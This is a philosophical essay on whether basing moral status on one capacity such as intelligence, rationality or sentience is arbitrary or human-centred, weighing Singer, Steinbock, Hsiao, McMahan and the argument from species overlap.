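# Is It Arbitrary or Human-Centred to Ground Moral Value in a Single Capacity?

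## What moral status is, and how a capacity could ground it

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something. Philosophers use the idea to ask which beings count in ethics, such as adult humans, infants, embryos, dogs, fish and perhaps trees. Many of their answers appeal to a capacity, such as the ability to reason, to feel or to set goals for oneself. On these views, a being counts because it has that capacity, and a being without it counts for less or for nothing. Critics have long objected that singling out one capacity is arbitrary, or that the favoured capacity is just one at which humans excel. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the theories claim, and those claims are easy to confuse with one another.

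### Status, patients and agents

Someone who smashes a painting may wrong its owner but does not wrong the painting. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) start with this example and then consider a person who beats a wild bird to death. Nobody owns the bird, and nobody else will ever find out. The beating still seems wrong, and neither property rights nor the feelings of bird lovers can explain why. DeGrazia and Millum conclude that the beating wrongs the bird itself, which means that the bird has moral status.

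A moral patient is any being that has moral status, and a newborn baby is the standard example. A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and that others can hold responsible, such as an adult who makes a promise and knows that breaking it would be wrong. Most adults are both, but a newborn is only a patient because it can't yet act on moral reasons or be held responsible. Usage varies a little. Tom Regan, in *The Case for Animal Rights*, used "moral patient" only for beings that are not also agents, and some writers prefer "moral standing" or "moral considerability" to "moral status".

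The reasons that come with moral status are impartial. A father has a special reason not to kill his own child, but only the reason he shares with strangers reflects the child's status. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also warns against inferring status from the strength of a reason. It may be more urgent to save a human than a rabbit because the human loses more by dying, even if the two have the same status. Many non-utilitarian philosophers also speak of full moral status, the highest level, which brings a very strong presumption against killing a being or experimenting on it. On some views, it also brings strong reasons to aid the being and treat it fairly.

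*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) quotes David DeGrazia's definition of moral status. X has moral status when moral agents have obligations regarding X, X has interests, and the obligations are based at least partly on those interests. X has interests if things can go better or worse for X. Philosophers dispute the requirement that X have interests. DeGrazia and Millum begin with a definition that omits it and requires only that agents have obligations regarding X and have them for X's sake. They then add interests to explain why paintings and cars lack moral status.

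Some environmental philosophers accept the interests clause but define "interests" broadly enough that plants, species and ecosystems have them too. Others do without the clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Brennan and Katz, who base moral status on not having been designed for any purpose, and Elliot, who appeals to naturalness. The definition without the clause is probably the fairer place to start. DeGrazia and Millum hold that only beings that can feel have interests. If we combine that view with the interests clause, anyone who thinks that an intelligent but unfeeling being has moral status is wrong by definition, before any argument about which properties matter.

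### Valuing a being and valuing a state

Calling intelligence valuable leaves open where the value lies. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022), a survey of theories that attribute value to nonhuman things for their own sake, distinguishes valuing an object, such as a forest, from valuing a state of affairs connected to it, such as the forest's flourishing. Christine Korsgaard uses nearly the same distinction in *On the Value of People and Animals* to separate the two main traditions of modern ethics. Classical utilitarians place value first in pleasure and the absence of pain, and think people and animals matter because their lives can contain these. Kant places value first in people, and thinks their pleasures matter because they matter to those people.

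The difference shows when one being could replace another. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a contented hen and raises another just as contented. If value lies in states such as contentment, no value is lost overall, and Peter Singer has defended this kind of argument for animals that live wholly in the moment. But if the hen herself has value, the second hen's good life doesn't make up for the loss, because it does nothing for the first. Korsgaard agrees with Kant that there is this second kind of value, but thinks he was wrong to deny it to hens.

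Intelligence may be good in itself, as some people think knowledge or beauty is, so that a world with more of it is better. But this would not determine what anyone owes to an intelligent person, because it concerns only the total amount of intelligence in the world. Someone who killed a mathematician and somehow produced another who was equally gifted would leave that total unchanged.

Intelligence may instead be valuable because it is useful. The Abolitionist Approach's *A Note on Humanlike Intelligence and Moral Value*, an essay defending animal rights, gives a good example against basing moral status on that usefulness. We pay a brain surgeon more than a janitor because we value the surgeon's skill more, but nobody thinks this makes the janitor a more suitable subject for forced organ donation or a painful experiment.

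Getting from value to moral status requires a further premise, that the capacity makes its owner a being for whose sake others must act. Sarah Buss has tried to supply such a premise for the capacity to value things. Works of art and landscapes get their due only if someone appreciates them, and Buss argues that beings able to do this deserve awe and deference as very special instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people do not generally hold an instrument in the same regard as the thing it is for.

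### What a capacity-based account can claim

A capacity-based account holds that a being has moral status because it has some capacity C. The capacity must explain the status. Every animal with moral status presumably has cells, but having cells does not explain why anyone should care what happens to it. Philosophers call the property that explains a being's moral status the status-conferring property. According to *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, a plausible candidate must itself be morally significant, since otherwise it could not explain why its bearer matters. Other theories appeal to species membership or to a relationship, such as being someone's child, whereas a capacity is usually something an individual has in its own right.

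Someone who bases moral status on intelligence may be making any of four claims. The weakest is that intelligence is sufficient for moral status. This claim excludes no one, because beings without intelligence may have moral status for other reasons. Agnieszka Jaworska makes this kind of claim about the capacity to care, which she thinks is sufficient for full moral status but perhaps not necessary.

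A stronger claim is that intelligence is necessary for moral status, so a being without it has none. If newborns have moral status but lack intelligence, they are a counterexample to this claim, but not to the claim that intelligence is sufficient. DeGrazia and Millum reason the same way about personhood, by which they mean roughly having a sense of one's own life as a story. They accept that personhood is sufficient for moral status but deny that it is necessary, citing newborns and birds.

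The claim that intelligence is the only ground of moral status differs from the claim that it is necessary and sufficient, because a property can be both without being the ground. Singer, for example, holds that a being must be sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad, to have interests at all, but that its interests are the reason to give it moral consideration. A capacity can also be necessary and yet confer nothing by itself. Elizabeth Anderson holds that a being has rights against moral agents only if it and they can accommodate one another, and that further conditions must also be met.

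The remaining claim, that more intelligence gives more moral status, does not follow from any of the others. A philosopher can hold that reason is the sole ground of moral status and that everyone who has reason counts equally. Conversely, Shelly Kagan holds that every sentient animal has moral status but that its degree varies with the animal's capacities, so an elephant's interests weigh more than a lizard's comparable interests.

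Each of the four claims can be about moral status in general or only about full moral status, and the choice makes a large practical difference. Jeff McMahan ties the highest status to sophisticated psychological capacities but gives some status to every sentient being. On his view, a dog without the highest status still has protection, whereas on Kant's view it has none in its own right.

It also matters whether a being has a capacity, is using it, or could acquire it. A sleeping mathematician has the capacity to prove theorems but is not using it. Nearly all accounts attach moral status to having the capacity. If status required using it, people would lose theirs every night when they slept. Richard Arneson has explored the idea that, of two beings with the same capacity, one that uses it at some time would have a higher status than one that never does.

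A newborn cannot reason yet, but it has the potential to acquire that ability, and some philosophers think this is enough for moral status. Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no claim to command the army. DeGrazia and Millum similarly point out that a seed with the potential to become an apple tree does not already have leaves. Defenders reply that people do treat potential as a reason when they give music scholarships to promising children and prepare the young to vote. These examples do support helping someone develop a capacity, but that is much less than the protection due to someone who has developed it.

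It is also unclear where potential begins. An unfertilised egg and a sperm could together become an adult human, as *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* notes, but hardly anyone thinks the pair has moral status. Some opponents of abortion answer that a fertilised egg has a different type of potential, but it is unclear what makes that type morally special. DeGrazia and Millum do not rely on potential as such. On their view, if a woman intends to carry a fetus to term, harming the fetus will probably harm a later child, and that probability is enough to make it wrong.

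### Which capacity, and who defends it

"Intelligence" is the loosest of the terms used here. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals", a phrase that Richard Sutton quotes in an interview covered by StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*. Intelligence in this sense comes in degrees, and it doesn't require a being to have any particular goals or to feel anything. Rationality is the capacity to recognise reasons and be guided by them, which includes asking whether a goal is worth having. Autonomy, in Kant's sense, is the capacity to set ends for oneself through practical reasoning. Sentience requires none of these, because a creature that can feel pain and nothing else is still sentient.

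A being can have some of the four without the others. A brilliant schemer who never asks whether the scheme is worth pursuing is highly intelligent but makes little use of reason in the fuller sense. *Intelligence and Moral Standing*, an essay on Kant's linking of morality to reason, cites botanists who credit plants with problem-solving, telling kin from non-kin, and "prototypic intelligence". It argues that if moral standing follows cognition, many plants may have some moral standing. DeGrazia and Millum accept that plants process information and move adaptively, but doubt there is any evidence that they feel. On a broad enough definition, then, a root system might be slightly intelligent without being sentient, and anyone who grounds moral status in intelligence has to accept that root systems count or say what more intelligence involves.

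Kant, more clearly than any other philosopher, based full moral status on reason. He held that autonomy gives every rational being a dignity that has no equivalent, and that beings without autonomy may be used merely as means. Because his argument depends on rational choice, it belongs with theories of agency. He recognised no lower grade of moral status, and thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it could make people cruel to one another.

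Aristotle used a similar standard to rank human beings. He thought some people lacked the capacity for significant deliberation and foresight and were therefore "natural slaves" who needed masters with that capacity. On the usual reading, he also placed animals below humans because he thought they lacked reason. Descartes is usually read as holding that animals are mechanisms without thought or feeling. Because he denied them both, his exclusion of animals does not show which of the two he thought mattered.

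It is hard to find a living philosopher who defends intelligence as the sole ground of moral status. Recent philosophers have instead grounded full moral status in the capacity to will, plan for the future, be aware of oneself, care, or take part in communal relationships. All of these capacities involve cognition, but none is intelligence itself. Owe and colleagues group the grounds that philosophers have offered for nonhuman value into life, wellbeing, species, ecosystems, diversity, aesthetic quality and "everything", and don't include a category for intelligence. Julian Friedland has argued that beings with higher cognition deserve greater moral standing because such cognition brings self-determination, which makes intelligence a route to something like autonomy.

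Nathan Cofnas, a philosopher of biology, comes closest to being an exception. As his critic Joel Carini reports in *Is Human Worth Normally Distributed?*, Cofnas argued that moral worth is proportional to intelligence, all else being equal, because intelligence is both useful and good in itself. Even this is a claim about degree that leaves room for other grounds. Cofnas also infers a person's worth from the value of a trait they have, and the case of the surgeon and the janitor casts doubt on that inference. Carini objects that Cofnas conflates social usefulness with the credit people earn for their actions and with human dignity, when only usefulness, at most, rises with intelligence. That seems right, but Carini himself holds that dignity comes with membership in a rational species, so he has to explain why membership should matter in an individual who lacks the species' typical capacities.

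Philosophers generally assume that humans have equal worth regardless of intelligence. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, lists this among the platitudes that are "virtually universally affirmed". The live disputes are still about cognitive capacities. *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that no serious philosopher assigns a lower moral status to people who cannot see, hear or walk. An objection to "intelligence" therefore needs to be checked against autonomy, self-awareness and reason before it counts against any theory that people actually hold.

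### The charges

Critics raise four objections to accounts of this kind. The first is that the theory rests on the wrong property, because being clever does not explain why a being should matter, whereas being able to suffer perhaps does. The second is that a theory may leave out beings that plainly count, such as infants, or include beings that plainly do not. Critics who accept the property can still ask why moral status should begin at this degree of it and not at a slightly lower one. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* distinguishes this third objection from the one about the choice of property, and from a fourth, that differences in the capacity count below the threshold but are ignored above it.

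The last charge is that the standard is human-centred because it takes a description of ourselves and uses it to test everyone else. A theory can face one of these charges without facing another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats accounts based on sophisticated cognition as free of anthropocentrism, because a being of any species could qualify, but it also reports the common objection that these accounts leave out human infants.

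## Why this capacity and not another?

Critics who think that intelligence is the wrong property to base moral status on usually have an argument with two premises in mind.

1. If one being has a higher moral status than another, some morally relevant difference between them explains why.
2. A difference in intelligence is not, by itself, a morally relevant difference.

If both premises are true, a difference in intelligence cannot by itself give one being a higher moral status than another, and moral status cannot rest on intelligence.

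Almost everyone accepts premise 1, including people with repugnant moral views. Defenders of slavery usually justified counting slaves for less by pointing to some supposed difference, as Aristotle did when he said that natural slaves could not deliberate properly. Premise 1 therefore rules out very little until we know which differences are relevant, and nearly all of the dispute is about whether intelligence is one of them.

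### What "arbitrary" means

A choice of property is arbitrary, in the sense that matters here, if no reason connects the property with the treatment it supposedly justifies. This is different from a mistaken choice. In *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, Steinbock (1978) mentions the old argument that women should be kept out of school because they cannot benefit from education. The claim about women is false, but if it were true, it would be a relevant reason, because schools exist to educate people. Keeping women out of school because they have higher voices than men would be arbitrary, since that difference is real on average but has no bearing on whether someone should be educated.

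A choice is also not arbitrary just because it is hard to prove right. For example, someone deciding whether to boil a crab has reason to care whether it feels pain, even though that is hard to prove.

Suppose someone proposes that moral status depends on the range of colours a being can see. Most people have three types of colour receptor in their eyes, dogs have two, and many birds have four. On this theory, a pigeon counts for more than most people, and a colour-blind person counts for less than someone with typical colour vision. Colour vision is an arbitrary choice, even though it is a real capacity that individuals have in their own right and that scientists can measure. Intelligence has these features too, so they can't be enough to make it a ground of moral status.

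Colour vision does matter for some purposes. A railway may refuse to hire a driver who can't tell a red signal from a green one. Colour vision also helps people find ripe fruit and gives them a good deal of pleasure. Intelligence is far more useful and opens up many more pleasures, but these are differences of degree. If usefulness and pleasure don't make colour vision a ground of moral status, a defender of intelligence needs a different argument. The most promising suggestion is that morality requires beings who can reason but not beings who see ultraviolet.

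### Equality between people

The best-known argument that intelligence is not a relevant difference comes from Singer's *All Animals Are Equal* (1974). People differ in intelligence, as they do in strength, kindness and the capacity for pleasure and pain, yet most of us think a clever person's interests should count no more than a dull person's. If greater intelligence does not entitle one human to use another, Singer asks, how can it entitle humans to use other animals?

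Singer thinks it would be a mistake to base human equality on facts about ability. He agrees with the common reply to racists that abilities vary widely within every race. But we can't use that reply against someone who wants to sort people by individual ability and put the interests of everyone with an IQ above 100 ahead of everyone else's. Singer doubts that this hierarchy would be much better than one based on race or sex, even though it would ignore both. Relying on the reply would also make the case against racism depend on what research finds about the causes of average differences in ability, which Singer regarded as an unsettled question.

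Singer's alternative is that equality is a rule about how to treat people, not a description of them. The rule requires equal consideration of similar interests, whoever has them, but not the same treatment for everyone. A pig has no right to vote because it can't vote, just as a man has no right to an abortion because he can't have one. But a pig can suffer, and Singer holds that its suffering should count as much as similar suffering in a human.

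The argument depends on the premise that people's interests count equally. Arneson lists something close to this among the platitudes of moral philosophy, but someone could still reject it. Cofnas, who thinks that worth rises with intelligence, could accept Singer's reasoning and draw the opposite conclusion about people. He would then have to explain what, if anything, was wrong with the IQ-based society, and few people would want to be in that position.

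Steinbock finds a more serious gap in Singer's argument. Following the philosopher Kevin Donaghy, she argues that we can reject a society ranked by IQ and still think that some minimum level of intelligence entitles everyone who reaches it to greater consideration. Two people who pass a driving test get the same licence, even if one drives much better. Singer's argument therefore counts against the view that more intelligence brings more status, but it doesn't refute the view that reaching a minimum level brings greater consideration. Everyone in his comparison can also feel, so it can't show whether intelligence would be enough to give moral status to a being that felt nothing.

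Singer went on to say that drawing the boundary of moral concern at intelligence would be arbitrary, and asked why we should not choose skin colour instead. He seems to have softened this view later. According to *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, he wrote in 2009 that biological humanity is an arbitrary basis for moral status but that a certain level of cognitive ability is not, because cognitive ability is morally significant. The later view is more plausible. Intelligence clearly matters in ethics, but it is hard to say how.

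### One dose and two patients

Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients in equal pain. Ruth is a brilliant chemist. Tom left school at fifteen and finds long division hard. The drug would cure either of them, and the doctor wonders whether Ruth's intelligence is a reason to give it to her.

If intelligence is the source of moral status, and more intelligence brings more status, then Ruth's pain counts for more than Tom's only because she is cleverer. Her pain is no worse than his, and curing it would do no more good to her or to anyone else, so this view has very little appeal. If there is instead a minimum level of intelligence that brings full moral status, Ruth and Tom have both reached it, and the doctor has no reason to choose one over the other.

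Now suppose the pain would last for months without the drug and make it impossible to concentrate. Ruth would have to give up the research she loves, while Tom could carry on with his gardening. Ruth's intelligence is part of why she has more to lose, but the doctor's reason to treat her first is the size of her loss. If the illness weakened the hands instead, Tom might have more to lose. Intelligence can also make an illness easier to bear. Ruth may understand that the pain is harmless and will pass, while someone who could not understand this would be terrified as well as in pain.

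Ruth might be close to finding a treatment that would spare thousands of others the same pain. This too is a reason to treat her first, but it concerns the people she could help. It would disappear if she retired, and it would favour Tom if he were the only person in town who could repair the water pump. Nobody thinks that Tom's moral status changes when he learns to repair pumps or when his neighbour does.

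Intelligence could be the source of moral status, affect how much someone stands to gain or lose, or be useful to others. People can easily defend the claim about moral status with considerations that really concern gains and losses. Suppose that without the drug Ruth would lose ten units of wellbeing and Tom would lose five. Ruth's claim is then twice as strong as Tom's. If the doctor also doubles the weight of Ruth's loss because she is more intelligent, the comparison becomes twenty to five. The doctor needs a separate justification for the doubling, and Ruth's rich intellectual life can't provide it because the ten units already include what she would lose there.

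Steinbock doubts that we can fully separate the value of a life from the badness of suffering. She notes that Singer lets us value a normal human life above an animal's and asks only that we count their suffering equally. But she argues that we value human lives more because of the capacities people exercise in them, and that people in severe pain can't exercise those capacities. She concludes that human suffering is worse than comparable animal suffering.

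This is a good point about a disease that disables someone for years, although the disease is still worse because of how much the person loses. It does not apply to a brief pain, such as the sting of an injection, which hardly interrupts anyone's life. It also seems to imply that people's interests should have different weights depending on their capacities, which Steinbock does not believe. If pain is worse when it interrupts more valuable capacities, then Ruth's pain may well be worse than Tom's.

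### What the treatment is

A defender of intelligence can also object that premise 2 is too broad, because a difference may be relevant to one kind of treatment and not to another. Intelligence is relevant to the right to vote, since the vote is no use to someone who can't understand what an election is. Singer agrees that abilities matter in this way. In *Wszystkie zwierzęta są równe* (2023), a Polish translation of part of *Animal Liberation Now*, he writes that concern for children requires us to teach them to read, while concern for pigs may require only that we leave them with other pigs and enough food and space.

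Steinbock gives the example of slavery. People want to pursue their own purposes and not to be instruments of someone else's will, so she thinks slavery is an affront even to a slave whose owner treats him well. She thinks nothing similar is true of a horse or a cow, but that if an animal does have some form of this desire, we ought to take it into account.

These examples show that intelligence is unlike skin colour, because it helps determine much of what people owe one another. But the same reasoning also works against the defender. Steinbock herself says that a cat's inability to reason or take responsibility has nothing to do with whether one may pull its tail, which one ordinarily shouldn't do because it hurts the cat.

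Steinbock needs to identify capacities that give those who have them a "privileged position in the moral community" to show that human interests in general have priority. She suggests the desire for self-respect, moral responsibility and the ability to reciprocate. People can act on the thought that someone else's needs give them a reason to help, but she doubts that rats can. She argues that if rats bring disease into our houses and bite our children, we can't persuade them that they are treating us unfairly, so all we can do is get rid of them. She concludes that it is reasonable to give rats a separate and unequal status.

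This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Since persuasion won't work on rats, we may have to use force, but this doesn't make the pain we cause them less important. Steinbock even accepts that their capacity to suffer gives us some reason to kill them painlessly.

She also appeals to how people feel about particular cases. We would admire a Catholic charity that fed hungry children of all faiths on a first-come, first-served basis, but we would feel differently about someone who fed children and dogs on the same basis. We might feel this way because a child loses more by starving to death than a dog does, in which case the feeling isn't evidence about their moral status. Steinbock acknowledges that moral feelings can mislead us, as when Huck Finn felt guilty about helping Jim escape slavery.

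There is also some evidence that people who put humans first are not responding to intelligence. Singer describes research by the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues, who asked people whether they would help a human or a chimpanzee. Sixty-six per cent chose the human even when told that the chimpanzee had the more advanced mental abilities. As Singer says, this does not refute the view that intelligence should matter. But it makes it risky to treat a widespread preference for humans as evidence for that view.

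### Where explanations stop

A more general defence is that every moral theory has some premise with no deeper justification. If we ask why it is wrong to burn a cat, someone may answer that the cat will suffer. If we then ask why suffering matters, there may be nothing more to say. Having such a premise can't be enough to make a theory arbitrary, or else all theories would be.

Defenders of sentience also have to start from some claim they don't argue for. Puryear, in *Sentience, Rationality, and Moral Status*, argues that many animals have moral status because people can wrong them. His key premise is that anyone who makes a being suffer out of malice or callous indifference wrongs that being. Puryear is tempted to call this a self-evident truth, one that people can clarify but can't really argue for.

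The defence is sound but incomplete, because someone who based moral status on colour vision could use it just as well. We therefore need a way to tell good places to stop explaining from bad ones. It seems reasonable to ask whether the property helps to explain what is objectionable about the treatment. The fact that burning hurts a cat helps to explain why being burned is bad for it. If we were told instead that the cat could do algebra, we would still need to know why that was relevant.

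Reason does pass this test for some kinds of treatment. If a doctor overrules a patient's decision about her own operation, this is wrong largely because the patient was able to judge for herself. So a defender of reason can fairly stop at reason when explaining why overruling her is wrong, but not when explaining why causing pain is wrong. This doesn't settle whether sentience is a good place to stop when explaining moral status as a whole.

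### Whether morality is only for those who can reason

Hsiao (2015), in *In Defense of Eating Meat*, argues that a being has moral status only if it has the capacity for rational agency. He tries to justify choosing this capacity without relying on the intuition that it matters. He complains that philosophers often present their favourite property as obviously relevant, even though they favour different properties and can't all be right.

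Hsiao argues against what Perrine, in *Hsiao on the Moral Status of Animals*, calls the Argument from Consciousness. This argument holds that animals have moral status because they are conscious and can feel pain, and feeling pain would be bad. Hsiao accepts that animals feel pain and that pain harms them. But cutting a flower harms the flower, and a malicious program harms a computer, and he thinks neither is a moral harm. Those who ground moral status in sentience therefore have to explain why the harm of pain is a moral one.

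Hsiao's positive argument starts from the purpose of morality. Replying to critics, Hsiao imagines having to choose the members of a new association of otolaryngologists, or ear, nose and throat doctors. Nobody could do this without knowing what otolaryngology is, and he thinks that we likewise can't say who belongs to the moral community without knowing what morality is. Puryear reconstructs the argument in steps, which in simplified form are these:

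1. Morality is about purposefully pursuing one's own flourishing.
2. Only beings that are capable of what morality is about belong to the moral community.
3. Only rational agents can purposefully pursue their own flourishing.
4. So only rational agents belong to the moral community.
5. Only members of the moral community have moral status.
6. So only rational agents have moral status.

Hsiao uses "rational agent" to mean a being that can understand what is good, deliberate about it and act for its sake. He denies that any animal can do this, and points out that nobody thinks a lion does wrong by eating a zebra. But he holds that infants and severely disabled people have the capacity because of their human nature, a claim that has its own difficulties.

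If Hsiao's argument works, his choice of rational agency is not arbitrary, because the purpose of morality connects rational agency with moral status. He makes this point against his critics, and he is right, but his argument could still be mistaken.

Hsiao says it is hard to see what morality could be except a code for guiding action towards flourishing. Puryear replies that even if morality is partly about pursuing one's own flourishing, it is also about how one treats others, and so about wronging and being wronged. On this view, a being that others can wrong is capable of something that morality is about, whether or not it can reason. Puryear adds that since the eighteenth century philosophers have also said that morality is about the general happiness, respect for the moral law, or compassion.

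Hsiao himself quotes Bernard Gert's definition of morality as a public system that applies to all rational persons, governs behaviour that affects others and aims to lessen harm. Under this definition, rational persons must follow the rules, but the "others" whom the rules protect need not be rational.

Puryear also shows that reasoning of the same form as Hsiao's can include many animals in the moral community if it starts from a different description of morality. If morality is about suffering, and the moral community consists of the beings capable of what morality is about, then every being that can suffer belongs to it. This doesn't prove that sentience is the right basis, but it does show that Hsiao's conclusion depends almost entirely on how he first describes morality.

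In *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, Norcross (2004) had already criticised the more general idea that moral patients must be moral agents. He agrees that a being that can't respond to moral reasons can't have duties or deserve blame, so someone who punishes a dog is only trying to change how it behaves. But he sees no reason why lacking this ability should affect how much the dog's interests count. Some of his students complained that it was unfair for humans to bear moral responsibilities without getting extra consideration in return. He answers that full status as a moral patient is not a reward for being a moral agent. In his view, it is no more unfair for only humans to have duties than for real animals to have moral status when stuffed toys have none.

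The same point applies to Hsiao's comparison with the doctors. An association of otolaryngologists admits only otolaryngologists, but its members' duties are largely to their patients, who don't need to know any medicine. Hsiao would answer that moral patients are a kind of impoverished moral agent, beings whose nature includes rational agency even if they can't exercise it. But he bases this claim on the argument about the purpose of morality, so he can't use it to defend that argument. His view also has the unattractive consequence, which he accepts, that a man who tortures a dog for fun harms the dog but does moral harm only to himself or other people.

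Puryear also answers the challenge about flowers and computers. A working compressor matters *for* an air conditioner, which can't run properly without one, but it doesn't matter *to* the air conditioner, which doesn't value or prefer anything. Pain does matter to the being that feels it. This is a real difference between pain and the other harms Hsiao mentions. Hsiao could still ask why it is a moral difference, and Puryear would probably have to rely on the premise he is tempted to call self-evident.

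Mary Anne Warren, another philosopher who gives stronger rights to people than to animals, has a more practical argument. She thinks that reason is morally relevant because it helps people cooperate and solve problems without violence. Norcross replies that this depends on who should benefit from the cooperation. If all sentient beings should, animals' inability to reciprocate may affect how we look after their interests, but it does not make those interests less important. If only humans should, Warren's argument assumes the priority of human interests that it was meant to establish.

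There are still things we can owe only to beings who can reason, such as keeping a promise to them or giving them a say in the laws they have to obey. We can therefore owe more kinds of things to Ruth and Tom than to a cat. But this does not make the cat's pain count for less than an equal pain of theirs, and neither Steinbock nor Hsiao gives a convincing reason to think it does. Kantians have another argument, which is based on the idea that rational choice is the source of value and does not depend on Hsiao's view of what morality is for.

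## Humans who lack the capacity and animals who have it

Hsiao says infants are rational agents by nature, because otherwise his theory would give newborns no moral status. Anyone who bases moral status on reason or intelligence has a similar problem, since some humans can't reason and some animals come closer to it than those humans do. Philosophers have stated this problem as a short argument.

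1. A being's moral status depends only on the capacities it has.
2. Some humans have capacities no greater than those of some animals.
3. So those humans have no higher moral status than those animals.

Versions of this argument go back at least to the ancient philosopher Porphyry, and Singer and Regan made it famous in the 1970s. Many people now avoid its traditional name, the argument from marginal cases, because it suggests that infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities are only marginally human, and that they matter only so far as they resemble clever adults. It is also strange to call infancy marginal when everyone has been an infant. The newer name, the argument from species overlap, implies only that the capacities of humans and other animals overlap.

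Premise 1 is a strict form of what James Rachels called moral individualism, the view that how we may treat an individual depends on its own characteristics, not on the groups it belongs to. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) defends a looser form. He accepts that parents have special reasons, but thinks that the reasons everyone shares not to kill or harm an individual come from what that individual is like.

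Premise 2 is true of newborns, but within a year or two they usually surpass the animals they are compared to. The argument is therefore mostly about humans whose potential is also no greater than an animal's. Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, sees no reason to assume that there are any such people. McMahan replies that some infants are born with anencephaly, lacking most of the upper brain, and are never conscious. He thinks it would be surprising if no human brain ever developed only to a point between theirs and a typical adult's.

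This makes premise 2 likely, but it doesn't show which people it is true of. The entry on cognitive disability in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that as relatives and carers spend more time with a person who at first seemed unresponsive, they often recognize more of that person's wishes and moods. We should therefore be cautious about concluding that any actual person has the mental capacities of a dog.

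### Raising animals or lowering humans

The conclusion gives some humans and some animals equal moral value, but doesn't determine how much. An opponent of animal experiments can add that painful experiments on severely disabled people are wrong, and conclude that they are also wrong on chimpanzees. Someone else can just as consistently add that such experiments on chimpanzees are permissible, and conclude that they are also permissible on severely disabled people.

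Most people accept a combination of views that is inconsistent with premises 1 and 2. Many think that researchers may seriously harm primates if human health stands to gain enough. But they also think that researchers may not enrol a cognitively disabled person in a potentially harmful study unless she is likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and her legal representative consents. They would apply these conditions even if she understood the study no better than a chimpanzee would.

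People usually meet the argument in books that defend animals, but it can also lower the status of humans. *Constructing Moral Equality* quotes Singer himself proposing that we "abandon the idea of the equal value of all human beings" and let moral status vary with aspects of cognitive ability. McMahan would revise common beliefs in both directions, though he would change those about animals more. He rejects raising everyone to the highest level because of what this would imply about anencephalic infants, who can never be conscious. If killing such an infant is seriously wrong, and only capacities matter, then killing an animal that can never be conscious is also seriously wrong, which he finds unacceptable.

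Some philosophers think the conclusion discredits the argument. Curtis and Vehmas say we are more confident that all humans are equal, and higher in status than other animals, than we could be of any argument against this. That is a reason to suspect one of the premises, but we still wouldn't know which one is false or why. People have also been very confident of moral beliefs that turned out to be prejudices.

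We need a reason beyond the comparison itself to decide whether to raise our concern for animals or lower it for humans. In the case of pain, we have a good one. A severely disabled child's pain matters because of how it feels to her, and a chimpanzee's pain matters for the same reason, so we should raise our concern for the chimpanzee. The choice is harder for killing, because some of the reasons not to kill people concern plans and hopes that neither the child nor the chimpanzee may have. McMahan (2008), in *Challenges To Human Equality*, considers whether anything could make all humans equal in this respect, and is sceptical.

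### Potential

Suppose Ella is a newborn who can feel pain and enjoys being held, but who will never be able to reason because of the way her brain has developed. Suppose also that scientists alter the brain of Kito, a chimpanzee, and over several years he becomes as intelligent and self-aware as a typical adult human.

Kito's case is a version of one of McMahan's examples, and it could become real. Arnason, in *The Moral Status of Cognitively Enhanced Monkeys and Other Novel Beings*, takes seriously the possibility that neuroscientists will genetically modify primates to have human-like cognitive abilities. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) points out that not every such change would raise an animal's status. Engineered mice may need different care from ordinary mice, but we owe compassion to both. But if human rights are based on autonomy and practical rationality,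 chimpanzees who acquired these capacities would have the same rights.

Most people would probably agree that Kito should have them. *Against “Humanism”* makes the same point with the film character E.T., who is highly intelligent but not human, and whom it would be wrong to kill. Being human is therefore not necessary for a high moral status. The difficulty for those who rely on reason is to find something about Ella that gives her a high status too.

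The potential to reason won't do this. It helps with a healthy newborn, who will be able to reason one day, but not with Ella, who never will. It may also include far too many animals. In *On ‘Modal Personism’*, McMahan imagines giving a dog a gene sequence that makes new brain tissue grow, so that the dog's mind develops month by month as a child's does. If this were possible, an ordinary dog would, in a clear sense, have the potential to reason.

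A defender could answer that a baby's potential comes from within, while the dog's depends on a laboratory. McMahan thinks this difference is only one of degree, and he seems to be right. A baby also needs other people to feed, protect and talk to her for years before she can reason, and some babies need surgery.

### What is typical of the kind

A more popular reply is that Ella belongs to a kind of being that reasons. Carl Cohen, who was defending experiments on animals, wrote that disabled people who can't do what is natural to human beings still belong to the moral community, because "the issue is one of kind". T. M. Scanlon, who thinks we should act in ways we can justify to others, includes everyone "of a kind that is normally capable of judgment-sensitive attitudes", which are attitudes that respond to reasons, such as beliefs and intentions.

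Patrick Lee and Robert George hold a stronger view, close to Hsiao's. They think every human being has a basic natural capacity to reason from the start of life, although it takes years to develop and illness or injury may prevent someone from ever using it. On their view, Ella's status does not depend on what other people can do, because she has a rational nature of her own.

Their best argument is that people keep their moral status while asleep or under a general anaesthetic. If a temporary obstacle to reasoning doesn't matter, a defender can ask why a permanent one should. But an anaesthetised patient's brain still has the structures that will let her reason when the drug wears off, whereas Ella's brain has never had them. Saying that Ella has a capacity that nothing in her brain supports and that nobody could ever bring out seems to be just another way of saying that she is human.

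Tibor Machan, who defends the appeal to kinds, compares disabled people to broken chairs, which are still chairs and not monkeys or palm trees. This is true, but it doesn't settle how we should treat a broken chair. Nobody should sit on one just because most chairs can bear a person's weight. Ella is certainly human, but we still need to know whether this gives her the status that other humans are supposed to have because they can reason.

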